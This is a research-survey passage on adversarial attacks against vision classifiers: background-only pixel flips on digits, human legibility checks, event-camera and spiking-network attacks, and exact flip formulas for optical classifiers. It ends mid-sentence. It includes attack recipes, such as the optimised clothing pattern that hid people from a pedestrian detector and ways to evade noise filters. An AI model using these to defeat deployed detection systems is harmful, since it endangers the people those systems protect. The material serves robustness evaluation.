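Changing pixels far from the digit can be a poor test of robustness. In a network whose first layer gives each pixel its own weights, a training update to a weight is proportional to the pixel's value. If a pixel is 0 in every training image, its weights keep their random starting values, unless the training procedure shrinks all weights. An attack on such pixels may exploit these untrained weights. This is a real weakness, but a designer could remove it by cropping the image.

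Extending the protected area a pixel or two beyond the strokes stops the attacker from thickening or joining them. It also stops the attacker from changing the pixels next to the strokes, which are often useful in an attack.

The tester can limit the size of each cluster of added pixels, for instance to three, so that the attacker cannot draw a new stroke. However, scattered dots can still line up into something that people read as a line. Isolated specks are also the easiest change for a noise filter to remove before classification.

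Another rule is to change only pixels at the edges of the strokes, which SCAR mostly follows. *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise* (2020) compares edge noise on MNIST to bad handwriting, with digits that are too thin, too thick or uneven. A tester cannot combine this rule with a gap around the strokes, because the gap keeps the background pixels next to the strokes unchanged.

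*Adversarial Ink* (2023) reverses the usual mask by changing only the ink and leaving the background blank. It shows a 7 that a network classifies as an 8, and argues that the result looks more natural than a digit on a smeared background. On a binary image, an attack under this rule could only erase ink pixels.

### When the true label changes

Leaving the character's pixels unchanged doesn't guarantee that people still read it correctly. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the two openings on its left side. If each opening is five pixels high and a pen stroke is two pixels wide, 20 added pixels can close both and turn the 3 into an 8. A classifier that then labels the image "8" is correct, so the attack is invalid even though it changed the classifier's output and altered only the background.

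Adding a bar across a 0 can make an 8, and closing the lower loop of a 5 can make a 6. An add-only attacker cannot reverse these changes or turn an 8 into a 3, because that would require erasing part of the digit.

Attacks tend to make background changes that turn one digit into another. If a classifier has learned what an 8 looks like, the pixels that complete an 8 are among those that most increase its score for "8". The risk of an invalid attack is therefore probably greatest with good classifiers.

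Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how few pixels it takes to change what people read. Their method needs no classifier:

1. Find the training image of a different digit that is closest to the original after small shifts and rotations.
2. Subtract one image from the other and group the differing pixels into clusters.
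3. Apply some of the clusters to the original, leaving out those that the new digit doesn't need.

The method was applied to 100 MNIST test digits. People read 55 of the results as a different digit and 34 as the original digit, and did not agree sufficiently on the other 11. The successful changes altered 25.9 pixels on average, and one turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. The method can erase strokes as well as add them, so a background-only version would probably succeed less often.

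Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the images that people now read differently. An ordinary network matched people's answers on 80% of them. A network designed to resist changes to a few pixels matched on 38%, and Binary-ABS, a defended network that thresholds its input, matched on 47%. The defended networks often kept their old answer after the digit itself had changed. A test that only checks whether the answer stays the same would have counted these errors as robustness.

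With about 25 flips or more on MNIST, people therefore need to check that the true label has survived.

No simple formula can replace this check. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always places images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Given such a measure, a program could label any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

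### Testing legibility with human readers

Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* that researchers often judge by intuition whether text is still legible after an attack replaces letters with lookalikes. The team collected human judgements of such text and trained models to predict them. The best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for predicting whether a string was legible was 0.91, and the best accuracy for choosing the more legible of two strings was 0.86.

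A similar model could screen out unreadable images before a test with people. It would need new training data containing images with flipped pixels. It should not be part of the attack's objective, because the attack might then find images that fool the legibility model as well.

The study by Tramèr and colleagues is a good template for a test with human readers. Each of 40 readers classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of readers agreed on the same new digit. All readers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so careless reading cannot explain the results for altered digits. The main weakness is that each altered image received fewer than seven judgements on average (about 2,000 judgements across at least 300 images), which is enough to estimate an overall rate but leaves the label of any single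 image uncertain.

A test of a binary attack could go as follows:

1. Fix the mask, the flip budget and the required level of agreement before running the attack.
2. Mix the altered digits with clean ones, and with digits that have the same number of random flips under the same mask.
3. Show each reader only one version of any digit, at the size at which people would normally see it.
4. Let readers choose any of the ten digits or "unreadable", without telling them the original label.
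5. Count a success only if the classifier is wrong and enough readers still give the original label.

Suppose an attack changes the classifier's answer on 80 of 100 digits that it had classified correctly. Readers keep the original label for 60 of the 80, agree with the classifier's new answer for 12, and disagree with each other about the remaining 8. The attack's success rate is then 60%, not 80%. The 12 relabelled and 8 disputed images are also worth reporting, because they suggest that the mask or the budget was too loose.

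### Small changes to many background pixels

Most evidence on background attacks comes from grey and colour images. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked Inception v3, a widely used photograph classifier, on nine images. Another network drew a box around each object, and PGD could change only the pixels outside the box, each by a limited amount.

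The network's mean confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class was not among its top ten guesses for any of the nine images. Without the image of a kite, which the network had misclassified before the attack, mean confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.0002. The attack changed about 49% of pixels on average, but only 15.5% in the image of a hammer, where confidence still fell from 0.93 to 0.0004. Some boxes cut off part of the object, so a few of the changed pixels belonged to the object.

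Rothberg and colleagues also attacked small networks with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, protecting the middle of each image instead of drawing a box. Accuracy fell from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST but only from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 accuracy may have stayed higher partly because the attack was weak. Their published algorithm for adversarial training computes PGD noise for the whole image and applies the mask afterwards. If the test attack did the same, applying the mask at every step would probably have lowered accuracy further.

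Binarising at a threshold of 0.5 would have completely undone the MNIST attack on blank pixels, because the attack could not raise any of them above 0.3. In *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) suggest that binarisation protects MNIST classifiers mainly by restoring the background to black. To test the idea, they blacked out the backgrounds of photographs and allowed PGD to change only the objects.

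Removing the background from MS-COCO photographs of everyday scenes raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 30.80% to 53.62%. An ordinary network's accuracy rose only from 2.28% to 3.01%, so the attacker hardly needed the background. Vaishnavi and colleagues describe the gains as an upper bound because they assume that the masks are correct and that the attacker can't influence them. The gains don't apply to an attacker who writes binary pixels directly, since thresholding leaves those pixels unchanged.

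### Larger changes and whole new backgrounds

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, allow small changes to the object and much larger ones to the background. Their dual-perturbation attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(x+\delta) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert\delta\odot F\rVert \leq \varepsilon_F,\ \ \lVert\delta\odot B\rVert \leq \varepsilon_B,$$

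where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss, $F$ and $B$ are the foreground and background masks, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the share of a viewer's attention predicted to fall on the foreground. Each step updates the two regions separately, clips each to its own limit and adds them together.

The dual-perturbation attack changed 100 photographs from ten ImageNet classes by an $L_2$ length of at most 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background. It reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to below 10%. The network had been trained on changes of length 2 over the whole image, so the attack was about ten times larger than the changes used in training. Training on the dual-perturbation attack improved accuracy by up to 40%.

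Tong and colleagues call the altered images unsuspicious but did not ask people to judge them. DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people look, usually predicted that more than 90% of attention would fall on the foreground. The attack optimised that same prediction, so the result is weak evidence of what people would notice.

Another approach is to replace the background entirely. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier choose the background's class.

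That figure comes from trying many backgrounds for each object and counting only the worst result. The most effective insect background fooled the classifier on 52% of objects that were not insects, and 66.55% of objects were vulnerable to at least one insect background. Randomly chosen backgrounds did much less damage. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with backgrounds from random classes than with backgrounds from the object's own class.

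*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to repaint the background while a mask preserved the object. New backgrounds lowered classifiers' performance by 13.64% on average, and backgrounds optimised to fool a classifier lowered it by 68.71%. The tests used 5,505 photographs, selected from 30,000 candidates because the object had a distinct boundary and an accurate mask.

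*Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) used a single computed pattern to replace the background of every image, with no limit on the size of the change. Its main targets were 19 object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1, for two of them. The attack pattern was computed for YOLOv5x.

| Detector | Original background | Random noise | Attack pattern |
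|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.261 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.661 | 0.574 | 0.547 |

Random noise accounts for about a fifth of the drop on YOLOv5x and most of the drop on YOLOv3. Lian and colleagues say that their attack transfers well between detectors, but on YOLOv3 the pattern did little more than noise. In a physical test, YOLOv5x never detected a bottle in front of a screen showing the pattern computed for it, but detected the bottle in 85% of frames when the screen showed random noise. The digital attack often failed on objects surrounded by other objects, such as people in a bus, probably because little of the altered background was near them.

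### A few pixels at a time

The results look very different when the attacker can change only a few pixels. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) traced the outlines of objects in 500 CIFAR-10 images per network and used a gradient-free evolutionary search to change one, three or five pixels to any colour. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

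| Network | Pixels changed | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 1 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 6.2 |
| AllConv | 5 | 51.2 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| NiN | 1 | 21.0 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| NiN | 5 | 75.4 | 60.0 | 35.2 |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 88.4 | 79.6 | 51.4 |
| VGG-16 | 5 | 92.0 | 79.0 | 48.2 |

A one-pixel attack succeeded less than half as often when it was restricted to the background, but restricting it to the object made little difference. On ImageNet, background attacks succeeded 58% less often than whole-image attacks on average, although the counts were small. For one network, there were four successes in 420 images (0.95%).

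The search missed some background attacks. On VGG-16, its success rate fell from 51.4% with three pixels to 48.2% with five. A perfect search would never do worse with five, because an attacker allowed to change five pixels can choose to change only three. When Wang and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, changing five background pixels, at least one attack succeeded on 66.8% of images. The gap between object and background attacks is probably real, but its size is uncertain for the larger pixel budgets.

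### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from how many pixels an attacker may change. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of mid-grey pixels, with 400 background pixels of weight 0.01 and 100 object pixels of weight 0.05. Changing every background pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 1, and doing the same to the object shifts it by 1.25. The two regions are therefore almost equally useful to an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, but an attacker who can change only one pixel shifts the score five times as much by choosing an object pixel.

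A binary attack with a tight flip budget is closer to the few-pixel case. With the same weights, shifting the score by 1 takes 20 flips in the object or 100 in the background. About half of the blank pixels may also be useless to an attacker who can only add white pixels, because turning them white would help the classifier. Background attacks on binarised digits are therefore likely to need many more flips than unrestricted ones, which makes it harder to keep the digits legible.

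Photographs also have backgrounds that provide evidence about the object, such as water behind a fish. Xiao and colleagues found that networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40% to 50% of photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The blank background of a binarised digit provides no such clue, so the 87.5% figure is weak evidence about digit classifiers.

The effect of changing the background also depends on the type of classifier. A diffusion classifier picks the class whose description best helps an image generator reconstruct the picture. It adds up the reconstruction error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh the object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports drops of 15 to 19 points when the background changes, far more than for OpenCLIP, which matches images to text directly.

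### Interpreting a background-only result

If people still read the image correctly, a successful background-only attack shows that pixels irrelevant to the true label can change the classifier's answer. It doesn't show that the classifier normally relies on the background, because an attack finds a worst case, and even a classifier that nearly always ignores the background may have one. Flipping random pixels under the same mask helps to distinguish a rare worst case from general sensitivity to the background. If random flips cause almost as many errors as the attack, the classifier is sensitive to any clutter, and the attacker's choice of pixels adds little.

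Using the background is not always a mistake. Xiao and colleagues note that people also use context, and about 35% of their test images needed the background for a correct answer. Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates this kind of training by cutting out the object, filling the hole and pasting the object onto another image's background. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) instead masks the image before classifying it. The masked version correctly classified several examples, including a jaybird on a beach that the unmasked baseline had classified as a sea lion.

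A failed background-only attack is even weaker evidence of robustness, because a real attacker may be able to alter the object. Rothberg and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial backgrounds, which reduced its loss under background attack from 2.96 to 0.23. But under an attack on the whole image, its loss was still 45.37, compared with 54.00 for an ordinary network.

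## Attacks on the on/off events of event cameras and spiking networks

Each pixel of an event camera works independently and reports only changes in brightness, so a still scene under steady light produces almost no data. A pixel sends an "on" event when the logarithm of its brightness has risen by a set amount $\theta$ since its last event, and an "off" event when it has fallen by $\theta$. Each event has a timestamp with a resolution of about a microsecond.

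*Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a camera with $\theta = 0.2$, so an event marks a rise in brightness of about 22% or a fall of about 18%. If a white sleeve 16 times as bright as a black one moves into a pixel's view, the pixel sends 13 "on" events in quick succession, because $\ln 16 / 0.2 \approx 13.9$.

Software usually sorts the events into time bins. With ten bins, two signs and 128 by 128 pixels, a recording becomes a grid of 327,680 entries. In a binary grid, an entry is 1 if at least one event fell into it, while an integer grid stores the number of events. An attacker on a binary grid again chooses which bits to flip, but now chooses a time as well as a place.

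### How a spiking network classifies events

The neurons of a spiking neural network send each other spikes, which are either present or absent at each time step. In the most common design, a neuron adds up weighted input spikes $x_j$ in a running total $u$, called the membrane potential, which leaks away over time:

$$u[t] = \lambda\, u[t-1]\,(1 - s[t-1]) + \sum_j w_j x_j[t], \qquad s[t] = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u[t] \geq V\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

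Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of the potential that carries over to the next step, and $V$ is the firing threshold. The factor $1 - s[t-1]$ resets the potential after a spike. The predicted class is usually the one whose output neuron fires most often.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, $V = 1$ and a single input has weight 0.7. Two events in successive steps take the potential to 0.7 and then to $0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05$, so the neuron fires. If the second event comes one step later, the potential reaches only 0.875 and the neuron does not fire.

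A spiking neuron's output $s$ jumps when its membrane potential $u$ crosses the threshold $V$, and this jump blocks gradients just as thresholding an image does. Attackers get around it in much the same way, by using a surrogate gradient that replaces the jump's derivative with a bump centred on $V$ during the backward pass. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (Liang, Hu et al., 2020) uses a rectangle of width $a$ and height $1/a$ as the bump.

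A neuron whose potential lies outside the rectangle still passes no gradient back, and sometimes the whole input gradient is zero. Liang and colleagues found a zero input gradient at the first step of the attack for 130 of 500 recordings from N-MNIST, a set of MNIST digits filmed with an event camera. When they trained the network with cross-entropy instead of squared error, the number rose to 256.

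### From a gradient to a set of events

Liang and colleagues turned the gradient into permitted changes as follows:

1. Scale the sizes of the gradient's entries to between 0 and 1, and keep each entry with that probability.
2. Reduce the remaining entries to their signs.
3. Discard any change that would take a bit outside 0 and 1, which leaves only flips with a positive flip score.
4. If the whole gradient is zero, flip each bit with a small probability, such as 5%.

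The untargeted attack succeeded on 97.38% of N-MNIST recordings and on all recordings from CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, against networks trained with squared error. Targeted attacks on N-MNIST succeeded only 16.78% of the time against a network trained with cross-entropy. Computing the attack with a higher firing threshold in the second-to-last layer improved its success on the unmodified network, so the low rate was at least partly due to a weakness in the attack.

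Liang and colleagues measured perturbation size as an average $L_2$ change per input element. Taken literally, their formula would let an attacker flip every bit of an N-MNIST recording without exceeding their strictest limit of 0.08, so the number of changed events is a more informative measure.

*Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack called SpikeFool. It approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface, looks for a change to a few input entries that reaches this surface, rounds the result to 0 or 1, and repeats. The attack needs a minimum step size because a tiny step near the boundary often produces no extra spike. Without this minimum, it succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST recordings.

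They compared SpikeFool with their own implementations of other attacks on N-MNIST and on a set of recorded hand gestures:

| Attack | N-MNIST success | Median events changed | Gesture success | Median events changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeFool | 99.53% | 256 | 99.87% | 200 |
| Liang and colleagues | 100% | 865 | 99.77% | 1,346 |
| Sparse Attack | 74.41% | 32,300 | 92.44% | 227,343 |
| PGD with straight-through gradients | 48.63% | not defined | 88.30% | 695 |
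| PGD on probabilities | 100% | 839 | 99.22% | 303 |

The last method treats each bit as a coin that comes up 1 with probability $p$, and applies PGD to the probabilities. To get a gradient through the coin toss, it uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation

$$x = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\left[\ln\frac{r}{1-r} + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]\right),$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\sigma$ is the smooth step $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $T = 0.01$, $x$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1 and rounds to 1 with probability $p$, but it still has a derivative with respect to $p$. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) combines this relaxation with a straight-through threshold to choose which events to add or remove. It also computes universal perturbations, which work on many inputs.

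*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun et al., 2025) reduced the number of changes further by measuring the effects of flips as well as estimating them. The attack takes the ten flips that the gradient ranks highest, tries each one separately, and keeps those that lower the margin. It repeats this with 20 candidates, then 30 and so on, until the network misclassifies the recording, and finally undoes the flips that had the least effect. On CIFAR10-DVS, it fooled the network on 82 of 100 recordings with fewer than 800 flips (0.24% of the grid). With no limit on flips, it always succeeded and needed a median of 303, compared with 491 for SpikeFool. On gesture recordings, it succeeded only 52% of the time under the 800-flip limit.

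An attack can also work on the list of events without sorting them into bins. *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data* (2021) adds "null events", placeholders that have no effect until the attack gives them a time. The number of placeholders limits how many events the attack can add.

### Fixed patterns and noise filters

*DVS-Attacks* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) tested simpler patterns alongside the gradient-based Sparse Attack. The Frame Attack switches on every border pixel at every time step. The Corner Attack fills a growing patch in one corner after another, and the Dash Attack switches on two neighbouring pixels at a time.

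The network's accuracy on gestures fell from 92.04% to 15.15% under the Sparse Attack, 9.85% under the Frame Attack and 0% under the Corner and Dash Attacks. The last two attacks keep trying new patterns until the network fails, which makes the zeros less impressive. Marchisio and colleagues judged by eye whether a change was small and did not report how many events each attack added.

Two filters that engineers use against sensor noise helped against the attacks. One removes events that have no recent neighbours, and it restored accuracy to above 90% against the Sparse Attack. The other silences any pixel that has sent too many events, and it worked well against the fixed patterns.

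Neither result held up against an attacker who knew about the second filter. A modified Dash Attack moves to new pixels before it reaches the filter's limit. When the filter's limit was higher than the attack's own limit per pixel, accuracy on gestures stayed below 23.5%. With the best filter setting, accuracy recovered to 71.21% against the strongest version of the attack. The Sparse Attack did not account for the first filter either, so the recovery above 90% probably overstates how much that filter would help.

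### Moving events in time

In *Time Is All It Takes*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) move existing events to other time bins at the same pixel, with at most one event per pixel, sign and bin. They add and remove no events, so a check on event counts cannot detect the attack. They limit the number of bins any one event may move, the total number of bins moved across all events, or the number of events moved.

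The attack gives each event a probability for every permitted shift. On the forward pass, it sorts the shifts by probability and makes each one if the destination is free and the budget allows. On the backward pass, it uses the weighted average of all shifts, which is smooth. Using the average on both passes lowered the attack's success rate on gestures from 98.5% to 84.3% under the limit on total movement, for the same reason that using a smooth threshold on both passes weakens attacks on images.

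Moving 4,000 events, 2.45% of the total, fooled one gesture network on 98.9% of recordings. When every event could move by one bin, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of recordings with a binary grid and 65.9% with an integer grid. Training against such shifts did little good, as a network trained on one-bin shifts correctly classified only 22.92% of unaltered gestures and 9.72% of attacked ones.

Yu and colleagues argue that these shifts are realistic because event cameras have timing errors, but their bins are long. An N-MNIST recording lasts 300 milliseconds, so each of ten equal bins lasts 30 milliseconds. If timing errors were at most 1 millisecond and events were evenly spread, only about 6% of events would be close enough to a boundary to change bins, and each could move only to the adjacent bin. The attack may still work under that restriction, but the published budgets do not test it.

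### On a chip and in front of a camera

Büchel and colleagues ran their attack on Speck2b, a chip with 327,000 spiking neurons. They computed altered gestures in simulation, converted the added events back into a timed list and fed the list to the chip. The attack succeeded on 88.05% of 777 recordings, compared with 93.28% in simulation. It added a median of 903 events, or 9.3%. The chip stores weights with 8 bits and drops some events when too many arrive at once, which may account for much of the difference in success rates.

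They also computed patches of events that make the network report a chosen gesture wherever the patch appears within the area of the original gesture. Averaged over 11 target gestures, these patches succeeded 77% of the time in simulation and 68% on the chip, compared with about 20% for random patches in both. But for "arm roll", success fell from 63.6% in simulation to 5.0% on the chip, which could not process all the events.

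Speck2b has a built-in event camera, but these tests used recorded events. Büchel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a flickering light in view of the camera. They leave real-world patches to future work.

Lin and colleagues tested an attack in front of a real sensor, although they targeted RVT, a conventional neural network that detects pedestrians from events. They designed clothing with a black-and-white grid pattern. To optimise the pattern, they rendered a moving person wearing it, simulated the resulting events and backpropagated through both steps, using a straight-through estimator to keep each square black or white. They printed the pattern on paper, assembled it into clothes and filmed people wearing them.

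With the detector's confidence threshold at 0.25, it missed the person wearing the optimised design in 74.3% of indoor sequences, compared with 4.3% and 0.0% for two sets of ordinary clothes. Outdoors, it missed the person in 46.0% of sequences, but there was no comparison with ordinary clothes. The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.01, the indoor figure was 2.1%. The physical test did not include a random grid pattern, so its results cannot separate the effect of the optimised design from that of any high-contrast clothing. In simulation, the miss rate was 4.7% with a random pattern and 63.1% with the optimised one.

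In simulation, the pattern worked best on the legs, with a miss rate of 21.9%, compared with 4.7% on the upper body and 1.2% on the arms. Legs move a lot when people walk, and a pattern produces events only when it moves or the light changes.

### Which events a scene can produce

Apart from sensor noise, the number of "on" events minus the number of "off" events at a pixel is roughly the total change in log brightness divided by $\theta$. Event cameras can cover a brightness range of about a million to one, so with $\theta = 0.2$ a pixel can send at most about 69 more "on" events than "off" events ($\ln(10^6)/0.2 \approx 69$). One version of the modified Dash Attack adds events of a single sign at the same pixel for 150 time steps, which no scene could produce on such a camera. The 50-step version would need the brightness to change by a factor of 22,000.

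| Pattern | Can a scene produce it? |
|---|---|
| Alternating "on" and "off" events in one area | Yes, with a flickering light |
| Bands of events along moving edges | Yes, with printed patterns or clothing |
| A long run of events of one sign at a pixel | Only until the brightness range runs out |
| One extra event at a chosen pixel and time | Only with precise control of the light reaching that pixel |
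| One event removed or delayed while its neighbours stay the same | In practice, only in a data file |

SpikeFool mostly adds events, about 28 for each one it removes on N-MNIST, and its changes often form small patches. This makes them easier to imitate with light than the timing attack's changes, but an attacker would still need to synchronise the light with the recording.

### More robust, or only harder to differentiate?

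Liang and colleagues concluded that spiking networks are more robust than conventional ones. On ordinary images, their attacks needed larger changes to fool spiking networks than conventional networks with the same layout, and fewer than 12% of adversarial examples made for conventional networks also fooled spiking ones. The larger changes are evidence of robustness only if the attacks on both kinds of network were equally good, and the 12% figure shows only that adversarial examples transfer poorly from conventional networks to spiking ones.

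More recent work also supports the idea that spiking networks are naturally robust. *MPD-SGR* (2025) attributes this to spiking neurons' noise filtering and the randomness in how they encode inputs. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) finds that the SEW-ResNet family of spiking networks resists attacks well without any defence, and links this to gradients with few non-zero entries. The study checked the size of the gradients to rule out gradient masking. Another spiking family, Spiking-ResNet, was less robust, so spikes alone do not explain the result.

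In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bu and colleagues (2023) used neurons' firing rates to build a stronger attack and concluded that networks of leaky neurons do not provide enough security. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an undefended network's accuracy fell to 5.92% under FGSM on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

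The strongest evidence that weak attacks make networks look more robust than they are comes from Lun and colleagues, who attacked the same networks with different surrogate gradients. On one CIFAR-10 network, FGSM with a budget of 8/255 succeeded between 27.20% and 79.56% of the time, depending only on the surrogate. The surrogate used in training gave 52.36%, and the best one adapted its width to the spread of the network's membrane potentials. On an adversarially trained network, switching from the training surrogate to the adaptive one raised PGD's success rate from 28.23% to 62.16%. On integer grids from CIFAR10-DVS, however, the two surrogates' success rates were within two percentage points of each other.

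Other studies describe the same problem. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the training surrogate can give a false sense of security, and tries several surrogates until one works. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) finds misleading gradients in networks whose layers learn separately, and gets stronger attacks by computing gradients on a substitute network. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also considers standard gradient tests unreliable and proposes a surrogate that changes shape during the attack.

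Both sides may be partly right. Keeping membrane potentials away from the firing threshold makes a neuron harder to switch, since its input must change more, but it also shrinks the surrogate gradient, which weakens the attack. *MPD-SGR* trains networks to keep fewer potentials in the region where the surrogate gradient is non-zero, so either effect could explain a robustness gain measured with that surrogate alone.

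Attacks such as that of Lun and colleagues use a gradient to choose which flips to try, because event grids have too many entries to measure the effect of every flip, which would avoid the need for a surrogate.

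## Computing gradients through an optical classifier

Lenses, diffractive layers and scattering media respond smoothly to light, so a digital model of them has a gradient everywhere and, unlike a spiking network, needs no surrogate gradient. But detectors measure the square of the light field, and flipping a binary input is a large change, so the gradient can give a very inaccurate estimate of the flip's effect. For many optical classifiers, computing the exact effect takes hardly more work than computing the gradient.

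### The effect of one flip

Suppose a display writes a binary image into a laser beam, which crosses some optics and reaches a detector. If the optics respond in proportion to the field, each pixel that is on adds a fixed contribution at the detector. The field there and the detector's reading are

$$z = \sum_j u_j x_j, \qquad I = |z|^2.$$

The weight $u_j$ is a complex number. Its magnitude is the amplitude of the light that reaches the detector from pixel $j$, and its angle is that light's phase at the detector.

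Flipping a pixel with weight $u$ adds $du$ to the field, where $d$ is $+1$ for turning the pixel on and $-1$ for turning it off. Since $d^2 = 1$, the reading changes by

$$|z+du|^2 - |z|^2 = 2d\,\mathrm{Re}(z^*u) + |u|^2,$$

where $z^*$ is $z$ with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. The first term comes from interference between the pixel's light and the light already at the detector, and it equals the gradient times $d$. The second term is the reading that the pixel would produce alone. The gradient leaves it out, so it always predicts too low a reading.

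In an example with three pixels weighted 1, 0.8 and −0.6, an image with only pixel 1 on gives a field of 1 and a reading of 1.

| Flip | New field | Reading predicted by the gradient | True reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn pixel 1 off | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Turn pixel 2 on | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.24 |
| Turn pixel 3 on | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.16 |

Turning on pixel 3 lowers the reading from 1 to 0.16. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a reading of −0.2, which is impossible because a detector cannot record a negative amount of light.

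The error is worst at a dark detector, where $z = 0$ and the gradient is zero for every pixel, although turning on any pixel with a non-zero weight would raise the reading. This matters in an attack because a confident classifier sends little light to the detectors for the wrong classes, which are the ones the attacker wants to brighten.

### From one detector to the margin

In a diffractive classifier, the score $S_c$ of class $c$ is usually the total light falling on a region of the camera. Adding up the flip formula over the points $p$ in that region gives

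$$\Delta S_c = d_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} + E_{c,i}, \qquad E_{c,i} = \sum_{p \in c} |u_{p,i}|^2.$$

The correction $E_{c,i}$ is the light that pixel $i$ alone would send to the region. It doesn't depend on the image, so the attacker computes it once and adds it to every later gradient.

The correction can change which pixel the attacker should flip. Suppose the correct class has one detector with the weights above, a rival class has its own detector, and a fourth pixel is available. With only pixel 1 on, the rival's detector receives no light and the margin is 1.

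| Pixel turned on | Weight at correct detector | Weight at rival detector | Margin predicted by the gradient | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.40 |

The gradient favours pixel 3 and predicts success, but that flip fails. Pixel 4 looks almost useless and fools the classifier on its own.

Diffractive layers do not make the field nonlinear, however many of them the light crosses. The whole system up to the camera is therefore one matrix of complex weights, which allows an exact version of the greedy attack:

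1. In the digital model, propagate light backwards from each detector point to the display, which gives that point's weights for all pixels.
2. Compute the field at every detector point for the current image.
3. For each pixel the attacker may change, use the flip formula to compute every class's new score.
4. Flip the pixel that gives the lowest margin, and add $d_i u_{p,i}$ to the field at each point.
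5. Stop if the margin is negative or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 3.

For a display of 100 by 100 pixels and three detector regions of 10 by 10 points, step 1 takes 300 backward runs and yields three million weights, which fit easily in a laptop's memory.

Greedy search can still go wrong because flips interact. Flipping pixels $i$ and $j$ together changes a reading by the sum of their separate effects plus $2d_id_j\,\mathrm{Re}(u_i^*u_j)$. In the three-pixel example, turning on pixel 2 adds 2.24 and turning on pixel 3 removes 0.84, but turning on both adds 0.44 rather than 1.40, the sum of their separate effects.

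Only pairs of pixels interact, so the margin against each rival class is a quadratic function of the bits. Minimising that margin with a fixed penalty per flip is a QUBO with one variable per pixel, and it needs none of the helper variables that Singh and colleagues used for binary neural networks. For small images, an exact solver might prove the minimum number of flips that changes a simulated optical classifier's output by solving for each rival class in turn.

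The flip formula assumes that light meets the displayed pattern once. *Optical kernel machine with programmable nonlinearity* (2025) puts a DMD inside a cavity, where light bounces off it several times. When light strikes two mirrors in succession, its contribution to the output field depends on the product of their settings, so the field is no longer a weighted sum of the pixels and the formula is only approximate. The formula also does not cover the laser network of Ng and colleagues, in which the image triggers further laser emission. If a digital classifier processes the camera's readings, the formula still gives the new readings exactly, but the attacker then has to run that classifier on them.

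### Gradients with respect to a complex field

A digital model of optics works in complex numbers, and so do the gradients it returns. If the field at a display pixel is $e = a + ib$, the gradient of a real-valued loss $L$ is

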